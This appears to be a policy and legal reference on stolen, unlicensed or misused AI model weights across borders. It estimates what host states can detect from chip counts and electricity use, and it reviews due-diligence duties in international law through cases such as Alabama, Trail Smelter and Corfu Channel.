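# Stolen and openly released AI model weights across borders: what host states and their neighbours can do

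## Model weights, host states and the three problems they raise

Model weights are the numbers inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model that determine how it responds to a question or an instruction. A developer computes them at great expense and stores them in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model in any country, with or without the developer's consent. The host state is the state where the machines, their operators or the stored file are located. Its government may have had no part in making the model and may never have heard of it, but it is often the only authority that can lawfully send an inspector into the building or order the machines switched off.

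### From training to a file

Most of today's leading models are neural networks, in which layers of simple processing units pass signals forward. A weight is the strength of the connection between two units, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. In training, the developer's computers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, repeatedly measuring how far its output is from the target and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The first round of training requires the most computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this round takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model, adjusting the same weights in shorter rounds on much smaller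 sets of data, which can make it better at reading X-rays or teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

Running a trained model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. It leaves the weights unchanged and costs far less than training. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, then among the strongest models, and estimated the computing cost of using such a model at under half a cent per 750 words or so. Prices have changed since, and newer models compute for longer before they answer, but a single answer still costs a tiny fraction of what a training run does. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which the thief might work out from the weights.

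The newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the weights of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.5 terabytes. They fit on a portable disk drive and can be transferred in three hours and twenty minutes at one gigabit a second, or in twenty minutes at ten. Running the model is harder. It is still mostly limited to organisations with substantial computing equipment, though some developers have managed it on clusters of consumer graphics cards. The main reason to look to host states is that weights can leave a country in an afternoon, while the machines that make a large model useful stay where they are installed.

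### Why nobody can recall a copy

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers sees incoming requests and can refuse some of them, close an abusive account, or repair a fault for every user at once. These controls depend on no copy existing elsewhere. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer gives up these controls on the day of release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe release as "one-directional", meaning that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse the release.

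Websites that host models can take a file down, which stops many casual users but not anyone who has already saved a copy or knows somebody who has. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. It went out of official distribution, but according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, copies still circulate widely. A developer can likewise publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it. Safeguards are even weaker, because a user with some skill can fine-tune a model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, then pass the altered file on to many people who could not have made it themselves.

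Open release has benefits as well as risks. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI (itself a model developer), point out that outside researchers can inspect an open model, hospitals can use it without sending records abroad, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it. Defenders against cyberattacks can run it on their own equipment. For a state without a leading AI company, open weights may be the only advanced models it can use without a foreign firm's continuing permission, so its government has good reason to hesitate before treating a download as a threat.

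### Three cases

**(a) Training without a licence.** A firm from one country rents thousands of AI chips in a data centre in another country and trains a large model on them without a legally required licence. The host state is the country where the data centre is. The firm's engineers can use the chips over a network, so they never need to enter the host state.

Who is harmed depends on whose permit is missing. If the host state's own law requires a licence, the firm has defied the host, which has an obvious interest in acting. But the missing permit may instead be one required by the export rules of the state that supplied the chips. For example, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that on 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop companies headquartered in China from reaching advanced American chips through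 data centres in third countries. A breach of such a rule defeats the supplier state's controls, but perhaps nobody has broken the host's law, and its government can fairly ask why it should enforce another country's trade policy. The finished model might also later be used to harm other people. Because that harm is only a forecast at the time of training, it gives them little basis for a complaint, though it is a strong reason to require a licence.

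**(b) Running stolen weights.** Someone copies the weights of a closed model from a developer in one state (the state of origin) and runs them on machines in another (the host state). The developer loses what it spent, and the state of origin may lose a military or intelligence advantage. Third countries are also exposed, because a thief has no reputation or customers to protect and therefore has little reason to keep the safeguards the developer built in.

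By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that had leaked beyond recall. Meta's language model spread online in March 2023, and the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of its own in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. The two findings are compatible if a leak is not counted as a theft, though a host state would be dealing with much the same file of weights either way. In October 2026 intruders twice breached Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses. Inc. Russia lists model weights among the compromised data, while the company, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), spoke of "incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts. This is far less serious than the loss of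 a leading laboratory's best model, but it shows that weights are also held outside the leading laboratories. Even the laboratories' own security reportedly reaches only about the third of five levels on RAND's scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, falls outside this case. Nobody takes the weights, so a host state has no stolen file to find. If the new model is large, training it this way may instead amount to unlicensed training.

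**(c) Misusing open weights.** A criminal or armed group downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it against people in a neighbouring country, for instance to write fraudulent messages in their language, break into a power company's computers or forge a video of their president. Nobody has stolen the weights and the download was probably lawful, but almost all the harm falls on the neighbouring country.

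There may be two host states, one where the group lives and another where it rents its machines, and neither will necessarily notice much. The developer cannot help find the group, because a model that runs on the user's own equipment sends nothing back. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a US government review of open models, makes this point about foreign military research, and it applies equally to a gang. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models demand so much computing power and expertise that well-resourced groups account for most of the risk. These demands limit an amateur fraudster with a laptop to a smaller model, but they are less of an obstacle to an armed group with a patron.

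### What the host government knows and wants

A state that suffers harm from across a border has to decide what kind of government it is dealing with. An *unaware* government does not know what is happening. An *unable* one would stop it but lacks the law, the skills or the control of its own territory. An *unwilling* one knows, could act and declines to. A *complicit* one takes part, by ordering the activity, paying for it or protecting those who carry it out. Some invented examples:

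| Host government | (a) Training without a licence | (b) Running stolen weights | (c) Misusing open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | The firm rents chips through a local subsidiary, and nobody asks what it computes | The thief rents ordinary cloud machines under a false name | The victims live abroad, so nobody complains to the local police |
| Unable | No law lets an official enter the data centre or read its records | Police receive a warning but cannot identify the stolen file | The group holds land that the government does not control |
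| Unwilling | Ministers want the investment and see the licence as a foreign trade policy | Ministers see no reason to guard a foreign company's secrets | The authorities tolerate the group while it leaves their own citizens alone |
| Complicit | A state fund secretly finances the project | The state's intelligence service took the weights | Officials give the group machines, or shield it from arrest |

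The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An unaware government needs information, and an unable one needs equipment, training or a joint investigation. Neither remedy helps much with an unwilling government, which will act only if doing nothing becomes more damaging to it or somebody rewards it for acting. Sending evidence to a complicit government may do harm by warning the culprits.

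The four are hard to tell apart from outside. An unanswered request for help looks the same whether the ministry lacks experts or lacks interest, and a complicit government has good reason to claim ignorance. A state can also choose to stay unaware by never requiring data centres to know their customers. Parts of a government may work against each other, as when a regulator tries to close down an operation that the army protects.

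A neighbour can fairly easily end a host government's ignorance by sending it a specific warning and keeping a record of it. In 2015, a group of UN experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour online, including one that states should not *knowingly* allow wrongful cyber acts from their territory, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Because this norm covers what states knowingly allow, receiving a credible warning changes a government's position under it.

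### Two kinds of neighbour

Neighbours, in the ordinary sense, are states that share a border, a power line, a communications cable or a region, and these ties have practical consequences. A country that sells electricity across the border can see an unusual rise in demand, and could stop selling. Police forces that have worked together against smugglers for years already know whom to contact. Members of an armed group that has a language model may still cross the border on foot.

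For digital harm, though, nearly every state is a neighbour, because networks connect nearly all of them. A fraud run from a border town can reach victims on another continent as easily as those across the border. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest because the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" after release. This also limits what one state can do alone. NTIA pointed out that a country that banned open weights while others allowed them would have to block foreign websites to keep the files out.

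The two senses imply agreements of different scope. A handful of bordering states may trust each other enough to share police files or admit inspectors, but the machines that harm them could be anywhere. A worldwide agreement would cover those machines but would need the consent of governments that barely speak to each other.

### No treaty by name

No treaty yet governs unlicensed training, stolen weights or the cross-border misuse of open models by name. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not set out what a host state must do about weights on its territory. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no international consensus on open-weight models.

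Governments issued several relevant texts in November 2026, all of them political. The Paris Declaration acknowledges that the most advanced models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classes it as a diplomatic statement. Five days later the United States and nine partners, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration and said they would work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). This declaration comes closest to covering stolen weights, but its signatories declare a "common understanding" and resolve to set up working groups, according to the text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). China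 is not a signatory, and its foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings". Washington and Beijing had discussed an emergency channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA reported that it was not yet operating in mid-November.

A binding agreement could take a long time. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for well over a decade, but UN-backed talks on the subject ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to hold two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported. Those talks run by consensus, so any one country can block a result. For now, a government that wants to know what it owes its neighbours, or what it may ask of them, has to work it out from export controls, general international law, proposals that no state has yet adopted, and promises neighbours have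 made each other about older dangers such as armed groups.

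## What a host state can detect: a calculation for training and for running a model

A government's neighbours can fairly expect it to stop only what it can detect. Whether it can detect someone training or running an AI model depends mostly on how many chips the work needs, and training a leading model takes thousands of times more chips than running a copy.

### Counting the chips for a training run

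Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP for each weight in use and each token (a word or part of a word) of training data: two to produce the model's guess and four to work out how to correct the weights. The number of chips follows from the total:

**chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds)**

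The usual reference chip is the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Its rated speed is almost 10^15 FLOP per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). In a large cluster, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so each one realistically does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one H100 completes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and a run of 10^24 takes about 320.

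Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and about 1.4 kilowatts when its share of the cooling and the server's other parts is included. At that rate, the larger run needs 45 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 37,000 American homes. The smaller run needs under half a megawatt, about as much as two large supermarkets.

Meta's Llama 3 405B can be used to check the formula. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, who cite a record of equipment failures covering 54 days. The formula gives about 3 × 10^25 FLOP for that many chips over 54 days. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, places Llama 3 in a generation of models trained with roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the estimate is about the right size.

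Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI data cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open research project whose model has 535 billion weights but uses only 23 billion for any one token. With 18 trillion tokens of training data, the rule of thumb gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows what each run would need on H100s over 90 days, whatever hardware its developer used.

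| Training run | Total FLOP | H100s for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 225 megawatts |
| Worked example | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| Worked example | 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 1,300 | 1.8 megawatts |
| Marin | 2.5 × 10^24 | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |
| Worked example | 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

A developer willing to train for a year could perform 10^26 FLOP with about 8,000 H100s and 11 megawatts of power. Much longer runs are unlikely, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. In a test reported in *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), Nvidia got about 1.06 × 10^15 useful FLOP per second from each of 12,288 GB300 chips. At that speed, the same cluster would finish 10^26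 FLOP in 89 days. A GB300 draws more power than an H100, so electricity use falls proportionally less than the number of chips.

The biggest data centres could finish such a run before anyone outside noticed a change. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can do about 3 × 10^20 useful FLOP per second, which is enough for 10^26 FLOP in four days. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the site could train GPT-4 23 times a month, whereas the original training took 90 to 100 days. A government that hosts a site this large knows the site exists but still has to find out what it is computing.

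### Running a copied model

A finished model with one trillion weights takes up about one terabyte when each weight is stored at 8 bits, or one byte. Sixteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, hold 1.28 terabytes, which is enough for the weights and leaves some room for the text the model is processing. The chips fill two servers, which together draw about 20 kilowatts at full load. About 17 American homes use that much on average, and a single rapid charger for electric cars can draw more than twice as much, so no electricity company would send anyone to investigate.

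Kimi K3's larger file would need a third server of this kind, though newer chips hold more memory and bring the number down again.

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the chips for 90 days of the 10^26 run would cost about $139 million, and the two servers would cost about $69,000 for the same period. Epoch AI counted AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s in the world at the end of 2025. The training run would use about one in 500 of them, and the copied model about one in a million.

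Running a model at large scale still takes a lot of power. Two servers can handle only a limited number of requests at once, and an organisation that wanted to run a thousand such pairs day and night would need 20 megawatts and a data centre to house them. A state that stole a model to equip its whole intelligence service might well use enough electricity to be noticed, but a fraud gang would not.

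Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider inference difficult to monitor because the monitor has to know about every copy of the weights. They see promise in keeping the weights from leaving a closely watched data centre. This is sensible advice for the state of origin, but it doesn't help a country where a stolen copy has already arrived.

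### What each signal can reveal

A host government has several ordinary sources of information, and it collects most of this information for other reasons. These sources are far more useful for detecting unlicensed training than for detecting the other two cases.

| Signal | (a) Training without a licence | (b) Running stolen weights | (c) Misusing open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip imports | Good for thousands of chips, though lawful data centres import them too | Poor: two servers are a normal business purchase | Poor, and useless if the group runs a small model on ordinary computers |
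| Grid connections | Good from several megawatts upwards | Poor | Poor |
| Data centre permits | Good for new sites, no help with chips rented at an existing one | Poor | Poor |
| Customer records | Good: few customers rent thousands of chips for weeks | Limited: a false identity may stand out, but the computing does not | Limited: mainly useful after a crime, to trace a rented machine to a person |
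| Informants | Good: a large run needs many staff | Possible, but very few people need to know | Possible, from inside the group or its surroundings |
| Tips from other states | Useful, especially from the state that supplied the chips | Often the only early signal, because the state of origin knows what it lost | Often the main signal, because the victims live abroad |

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because hidden buildings may be hard to find and several sites can work as one. Chips are also closer to the activity that a government wants to control, and they come from a short supply chain with few manufacturers. Most host states have a further advantage because they make no AI chips, so every one in the country has crossed the border. But an import record shows only where a chip was going. The chip may since have been resold, or it could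 be in the right place but used for unauthorised work.

Electricity data has a similar weakness. A new 45-megawatt connection is hard to miss because it requires negotiations with the grid operator and probably new equipment. Once the site is running, its power consumption shows that the chips are busy, but not what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to tell training from other work by power use alone if the operator wanted to hide it. Data centres' customer records fill part of this gap if the law requires anyone to keep them.

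People may be the most useful source in the short run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to check what large groups of chips are doing. Three depend on features inside the chips or devices attached to them, and much of that technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, which could all begin with relatively little preparation. Satellite images are only a supplement. Whistleblowing works better when there are more accomplices and they are less loyal, which again makes large operations easier to detect. The Llama 3 training record shows 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and somebody has to deal with each of them. Two servers in a back room may need only one technician, who may be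 the thief. The paper limits its scheme to thousands of chips running for several months, so it would not cover an operation that small.

To deal with stolen weights and misused open weights, a host state therefore depends mostly on a warning from a neighbour and on having someone in the country who can act on it.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

The calculation so far assumes that dangerous models need very large training runs, which is becoming less true. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and a government that looked only for runs above 10^26 FLOP would have missed their training.

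Much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after their first round of training, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of ability. Epoch AI explains that generating the attempts in reinforcement learning is a form of inference, which machines can do with only loose connections between them. Part of a training run may therefore look like ordinary use from outside.

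Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, concludes in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that regulation of large developers should start at 10^25 FLOP and consider what models can do as well as the size of the run. By the formula, this lower threshold corresponds to 3,200 H100s or about 1,200 GB300s. A state could still find that many chips, but it would have to look into many more lawful businesses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would extend monitoring down to runs of 10^22 FLOP, which three or four H100s can complete in 90 days. Electricity use and building permits would not reveal runs that small, so a state would need to know where the chips are.

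LessWrong user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figures were really bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power, because unmonitored chips might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may well have used more than 10^26. Both can be right, since the best models may go on needing huge sites while last year's best, which could already do serious harm, come within reach of much smaller sites.

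### Training across several countries

Large companies already divide training among their own data centres. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were each trained across several clusters, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join sites in different regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. In much of the world, a network that long would cross several borders. Each site would still be enormous, so its host state could hardly overlook it.

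Training over the ordinary internet is harder to see. Participants train separately for a while, then exchange compressed summaries of their changes to the model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what its developers say is the largest run of this kind. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out at roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or one server, which draws less power than the two servers in the inference example. The resulting model was broadly comparable to Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023.

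Avraham and colleagues trained a model of 8.6 billion weights over 40 days with 330 contributors, most of whom used consumer graphics cards. The training ran at 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster and used only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP in total. Each contributor held just one slice of the model, so police who seized a machine would have found a fragment that does nothing by itself.

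Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4, so it is too early to conclude, as Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) does, that such projects have answered the objections to decentralised training, including its scale. Epoch AI found that internet training had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the largest models. It still thought internet training was unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because organisers would struggle to get enough chips, but it expected room for growth of 30 to 3,000 times. If 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model worth worrying about, Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that.

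Splitting a training run across countries also limits what any one government can know. If the 10^26 run in the worked example were divided equally among ten countries, each would host about 3,200 H100s and supply 4.5 megawatts. Each government might find its share, check it against a national limit of 10^26 and correctly conclude that nobody on its territory had exceeded the limit. The governments would have to compare their customer records to see the whole run.

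## What international law already requires of a host state

No treaty sets out what a host state must do about model weights, but an older, broader rule requires a government to take reasonable care that people on its territory do not seriously harm other states. Lawyers call this duty due diligence. It is part of customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law, whether or not they have signed a treaty. The duty covers harm done by private people and foreign agents. If a government's own intelligence service uses a stolen model to attack a neighbour, the state is responsible for the attack itself, however careful it was in other respects.

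### Four disputes that shaped the duty

During the American Civil War, the breakaway southern states ordered warships from private British shipyards, although Britain had declared itself neutral. One of them, the Alabama, left Liverpool in 1862, took on guns near the Azores and began attacking northern merchant ships. American diplomats had warned the British government while the ship was being built, but the government ordered its detention too late. The Alabama later called freely at British colonial ports. In 1872 five arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold. Their award, reprinted by the legal database Trans-Lex, required care "in exact proportion to the risks" that a lapse would create for the other side. They also rejected Britain's argument that its own laws had given it too little power to act.

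The arbitrators did not hold Britain liable for every ship. The Florida's builders claimed she was for the Italian government, according to *The Alabama Arbitration*, but the Italian consul knew nothing of her and the American minister told London who the real customer was. The arbitrators held Britain liable for her, even though a colonial court had cleared her. The Shenandoah left London as an ordinary merchant vessel and became a warship near Madeira. The arbitrators unanimously excused Britain for her departure and held it liable only for what she did after recruiting men in Melbourne. A firm that rents chips through an ordinary-looking subsidiary resembles the Shenandoah when she left London, until somebody warns the government about it.

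The award is weaker as a precedent because the arbitrators applied three rules from an 1871 treaty between the two countries, in which Britain stated that it did not accept those rules as law already in force when the ships sailed.

The next dispute concerned a lead and zinc smelter at Trail in Canada, about seven miles from the American border, whose sulphur dioxide damaged land in Washington State. Canada agreed in 1935 to pay $350,000 for past damage and to let a tribunal settle the rest. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938 and had scientists track the gas before its final decision in 1941. Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952) records the tribunal's holding that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another, when the case is "of serious consequence" and the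 evidence of injury is "clear and convincing". The tribunal then imposed permanent controls on the smelter.

The tribunal did not have to decide what a government must know, because everyone knew where the fumes came from. It did consider how much safety a neighbour can demand, and cited a Swiss dispute over a shooting range near the border between two cantons. The Swiss court had not required the removal of all danger, and held that a range near a border needed no more precautions than one in the interior.

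The central issue in the Corfu Channel case was what Albania knew. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, killing 44 sailors and injuring 42, according to The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949). Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because no state may "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of others (International Court of Justice, 1949). Albanian lookouts had reported the destroyers almost two hours before the first explosion, and nobody tried to warn the ships.

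The judges refused to presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory, and left the burden of proof on Britain. But they held that a government in Albania's position may have to explain itself and cannot just claim ignorance. Since a victim can rarely collect evidence inside another country, they also let Britain prove Albania's knowledge by inference, provided that no reasonable doubt remained. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and the nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore. When the court's experts sent out a blacked-out boat on a moonless night, observers on the coast saw and heard it. After the minefield was discovered, Albania protested about British ships but not about the mines, and opened no inquiry.

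The court found that the Royal Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines that November, as UNEP notes. Although Britain had been wronged, it was not entitled to enter Albanian waters and investigate for itself.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave its fullest account yet of due diligence in an advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the law firm Freshfields, in *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on states legal obligations*, calls this one an authoritative interpretation of obligations that do. The court adopted it unanimously, which had happened only four times before, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

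The judges traced the duty to prevent significant environmental harm to the smelter and minefield cases. It is a duty of conduct, so a state does not break the law merely because harm occurs, if it did what it reasonably could. But the state must have laws that regulate private operators, enforce them vigilantly, seek the scientific information it needs, assess risks and sometimes consult its neighbours. Richer states must do more. A state without the resources to obtain or act on the science may not be at fault, though it cannot use its limited means to justify undue delay or a general exemption. For climate change the standard is "stringent", because the scientific evidence of the risk is beyond dispute.

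The duty of prevention goes much further than the Corfu judgment, which required Albania to act on what it knew. A state under this duty must also find out about dangers it does not yet know of. But the duty protects the environment, so extending it to AI models would take an argument by analogy.

### Applying the duty to AI

A state that complains about its neighbour must show that the activity violates its rights under international law, since damage to its interests is not enough, and that the harm is serious. It must also show that the host government knew of the activity or should have known (which lawyers call constructive knowledge), had the capacity to act, and failed to take reasonable measures. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an online guide hosted by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, uses similar tests for cyber operations.

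A government that doesn't know what AI models are being run or trained on its territory, and has no duty to monitor this, probably breaches no obligation under current international law. It couldn't reasonably be expected to notice two servers running a copied model, and even a very large training run may look from outside like any other data centre's work. The law therefore does little to discourage a government from choosing to stay unaware. If the environmental duty applied to AI, ignorance would be a poor excuse, because the government would have to set up a system for finding out.

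Under either version, a government that receives a specific and credible warning must investigate and give some account of its findings. If it refuses, the neighbour can use the refusal as evidence, much as Britain used Albania's failure to open an inquiry.

The cases also treat a government that wants to act but lacks the legal power differently from one that lacks the practical means. After the Alabama award, a government can hardly defend itself by saying that no law lets its officials enter a data centre, because it could pass one. A government that lacks trained investigators, or has lost part of its territory to an armed group, has a better defence. It must still do what it can, even if that is only answering letters and asking for help.

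Of the three cases in this reference, the misuse of open weights can fit the duty best. Suppose a gang uses an open model to break into a neighbouring country's power company and cuts off the electricity. The harm is serious, and a state that did the same would violate its neighbour's sovereignty. Once warned, the host government must take reasonable steps, such as tracing the gang's rented machines, having them disconnected and arresting the people responsible. The duty applies even though the gang downloaded the model lawfully. It is less clear whether the duty covers fraud against private citizens, which is a crime but may not violate any right of the neighbouring *state*.

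A host state's existing duties under international law do not cover unlicensed training well. A breach of the host's own licensing law is usually a domestic matter, and a chip-supplying state's export rules give it no rights against other countries unless a treaty says so. Any wider harm is still only predicted, although a risk of significant harm would be enough under the environmental duty. Under the 2025 opinion, states must also assess the cumulative effects of activities that look insignificant in isolation, and a training run divided among ten countries raises a similar problem.

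Running stolen weights also raises disputes over whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace at all and whether the theft violates anyone's rights.

### Does the duty bind in cyberspace?

The best-known statement of a host state's duties over cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia. Under rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. Most of the experts did not think a state also had a general duty to take preventive measures. The CCDCOE likewise describes an obligation of conduct without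 a duty of prevention.

Governments as a whole have agreed only to a weaker, voluntary norm. In 2015, a group of UN experts said that states should not knowingly allow such acts, a norm known as 13(c) after its paragraph in their report. A second UN group added in 2021 that a state should take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end ongoing activity, but it did not expect states to monitor everything on their networks.

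Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France and the Netherlands are among the states that regard the duty as binding, according to CCDCOE. Costa Rica, Germany, Italy, Japan, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland also regard it as binding. In a typical statement, Norway said in 2021 that a state may be responsible if it knows of a seriously harmful operation from its territory and fails to take reasonably available measures to stop it. Canada, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have described the norm as voluntary. CCDCOE acknowledges the controversy but sides with those who consider the duty binding.

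Sceptics argue that states have no general duty of due diligence. Kenny (2023), in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, argues that such duties come from specific rules, such as those on the environment, and that the consensus at the UN shows states treating the cyber version as voluntary. Governments have sometimes written a binding duty to control private groups when they wanted one, as the Security Council did for weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540. Other lawyers reply that a patchwork of existing duties already applies online, even without a special cyber rule.

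The Corfu judgment gives the second view some support. The judges described "every State's obligation" and did not limit it to the sea, and it would be odd if it did not also cover acts carried out by computer. But customary law depends on what states do and accept, and only a small share of the world's governments have publicly called the cyber duty binding. A neighbour that relies on the duty today has a respectable argument against a government that has accepted it, such as France's, and a much weaker one against Britain's.

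In practice, both sides expect a warned government to do much the same things, but the consequences of failing to do them differ. Breaking a binding duty entitles the victim to compensation and may justify countermeasures, while ignoring a voluntary norm exposes a government mainly to criticism. A voluntary norm can still have some legal effect where a binding duty exists, because the International Court of Justice accepts that non-binding standards can help determine how much care the duty requires.

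### Is stealing weights unlawful?

A private hacker who copies a company's weights commits a crime under the national law of most countries. Governments disagree about whether a state wrongs another under international law when its agents do the copying, because many of them also spy. Kurosaki (2026) sorts these governments into three camps in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*.

| Camp | Who belongs to it | When a cyber intrusion violates international law | Weights copied from a system that keeps working |
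|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sovereignty | France and the African Union | Whenever a state enters another's systems without permission | A violation |
| Effects-based | The *Tallinn Manual*, Japan and most Western states | When it causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with inherently governmental functions | Usually no violation |
| Operational latitude | The United Kingdom and the United States | Britain looks for coercive intervention; the United States says only that a violation is possible "in certain circumstances" | No violation on Britain's view; unclear on the American one |

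The effects-based test does not cover this kind of theft because copying the weights leaves the developer's servers working as before. The developer's loss is that someone else now has the model too. Britain's approach does not help the victim either, since an intervention must coerce a government, and secretly copying a file does not force any government to change its policy.

The second and third camps draw on an older view that international law does not prohibit espionage as such. In 2015, the US government's personnel office disclosed that intruders had taken the records of more than 21 million people. Kurosaki recalls that a former head of the CIA called the operation "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki thinks stealing weights is different because the thief gains the capability itself, not only information. The United States also treated the loss of weights as a security matter when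 it placed export controls on them, although it rescinded those controls in May 2025. Austria has argued that industrial cyber espionage can violate sovereignty.

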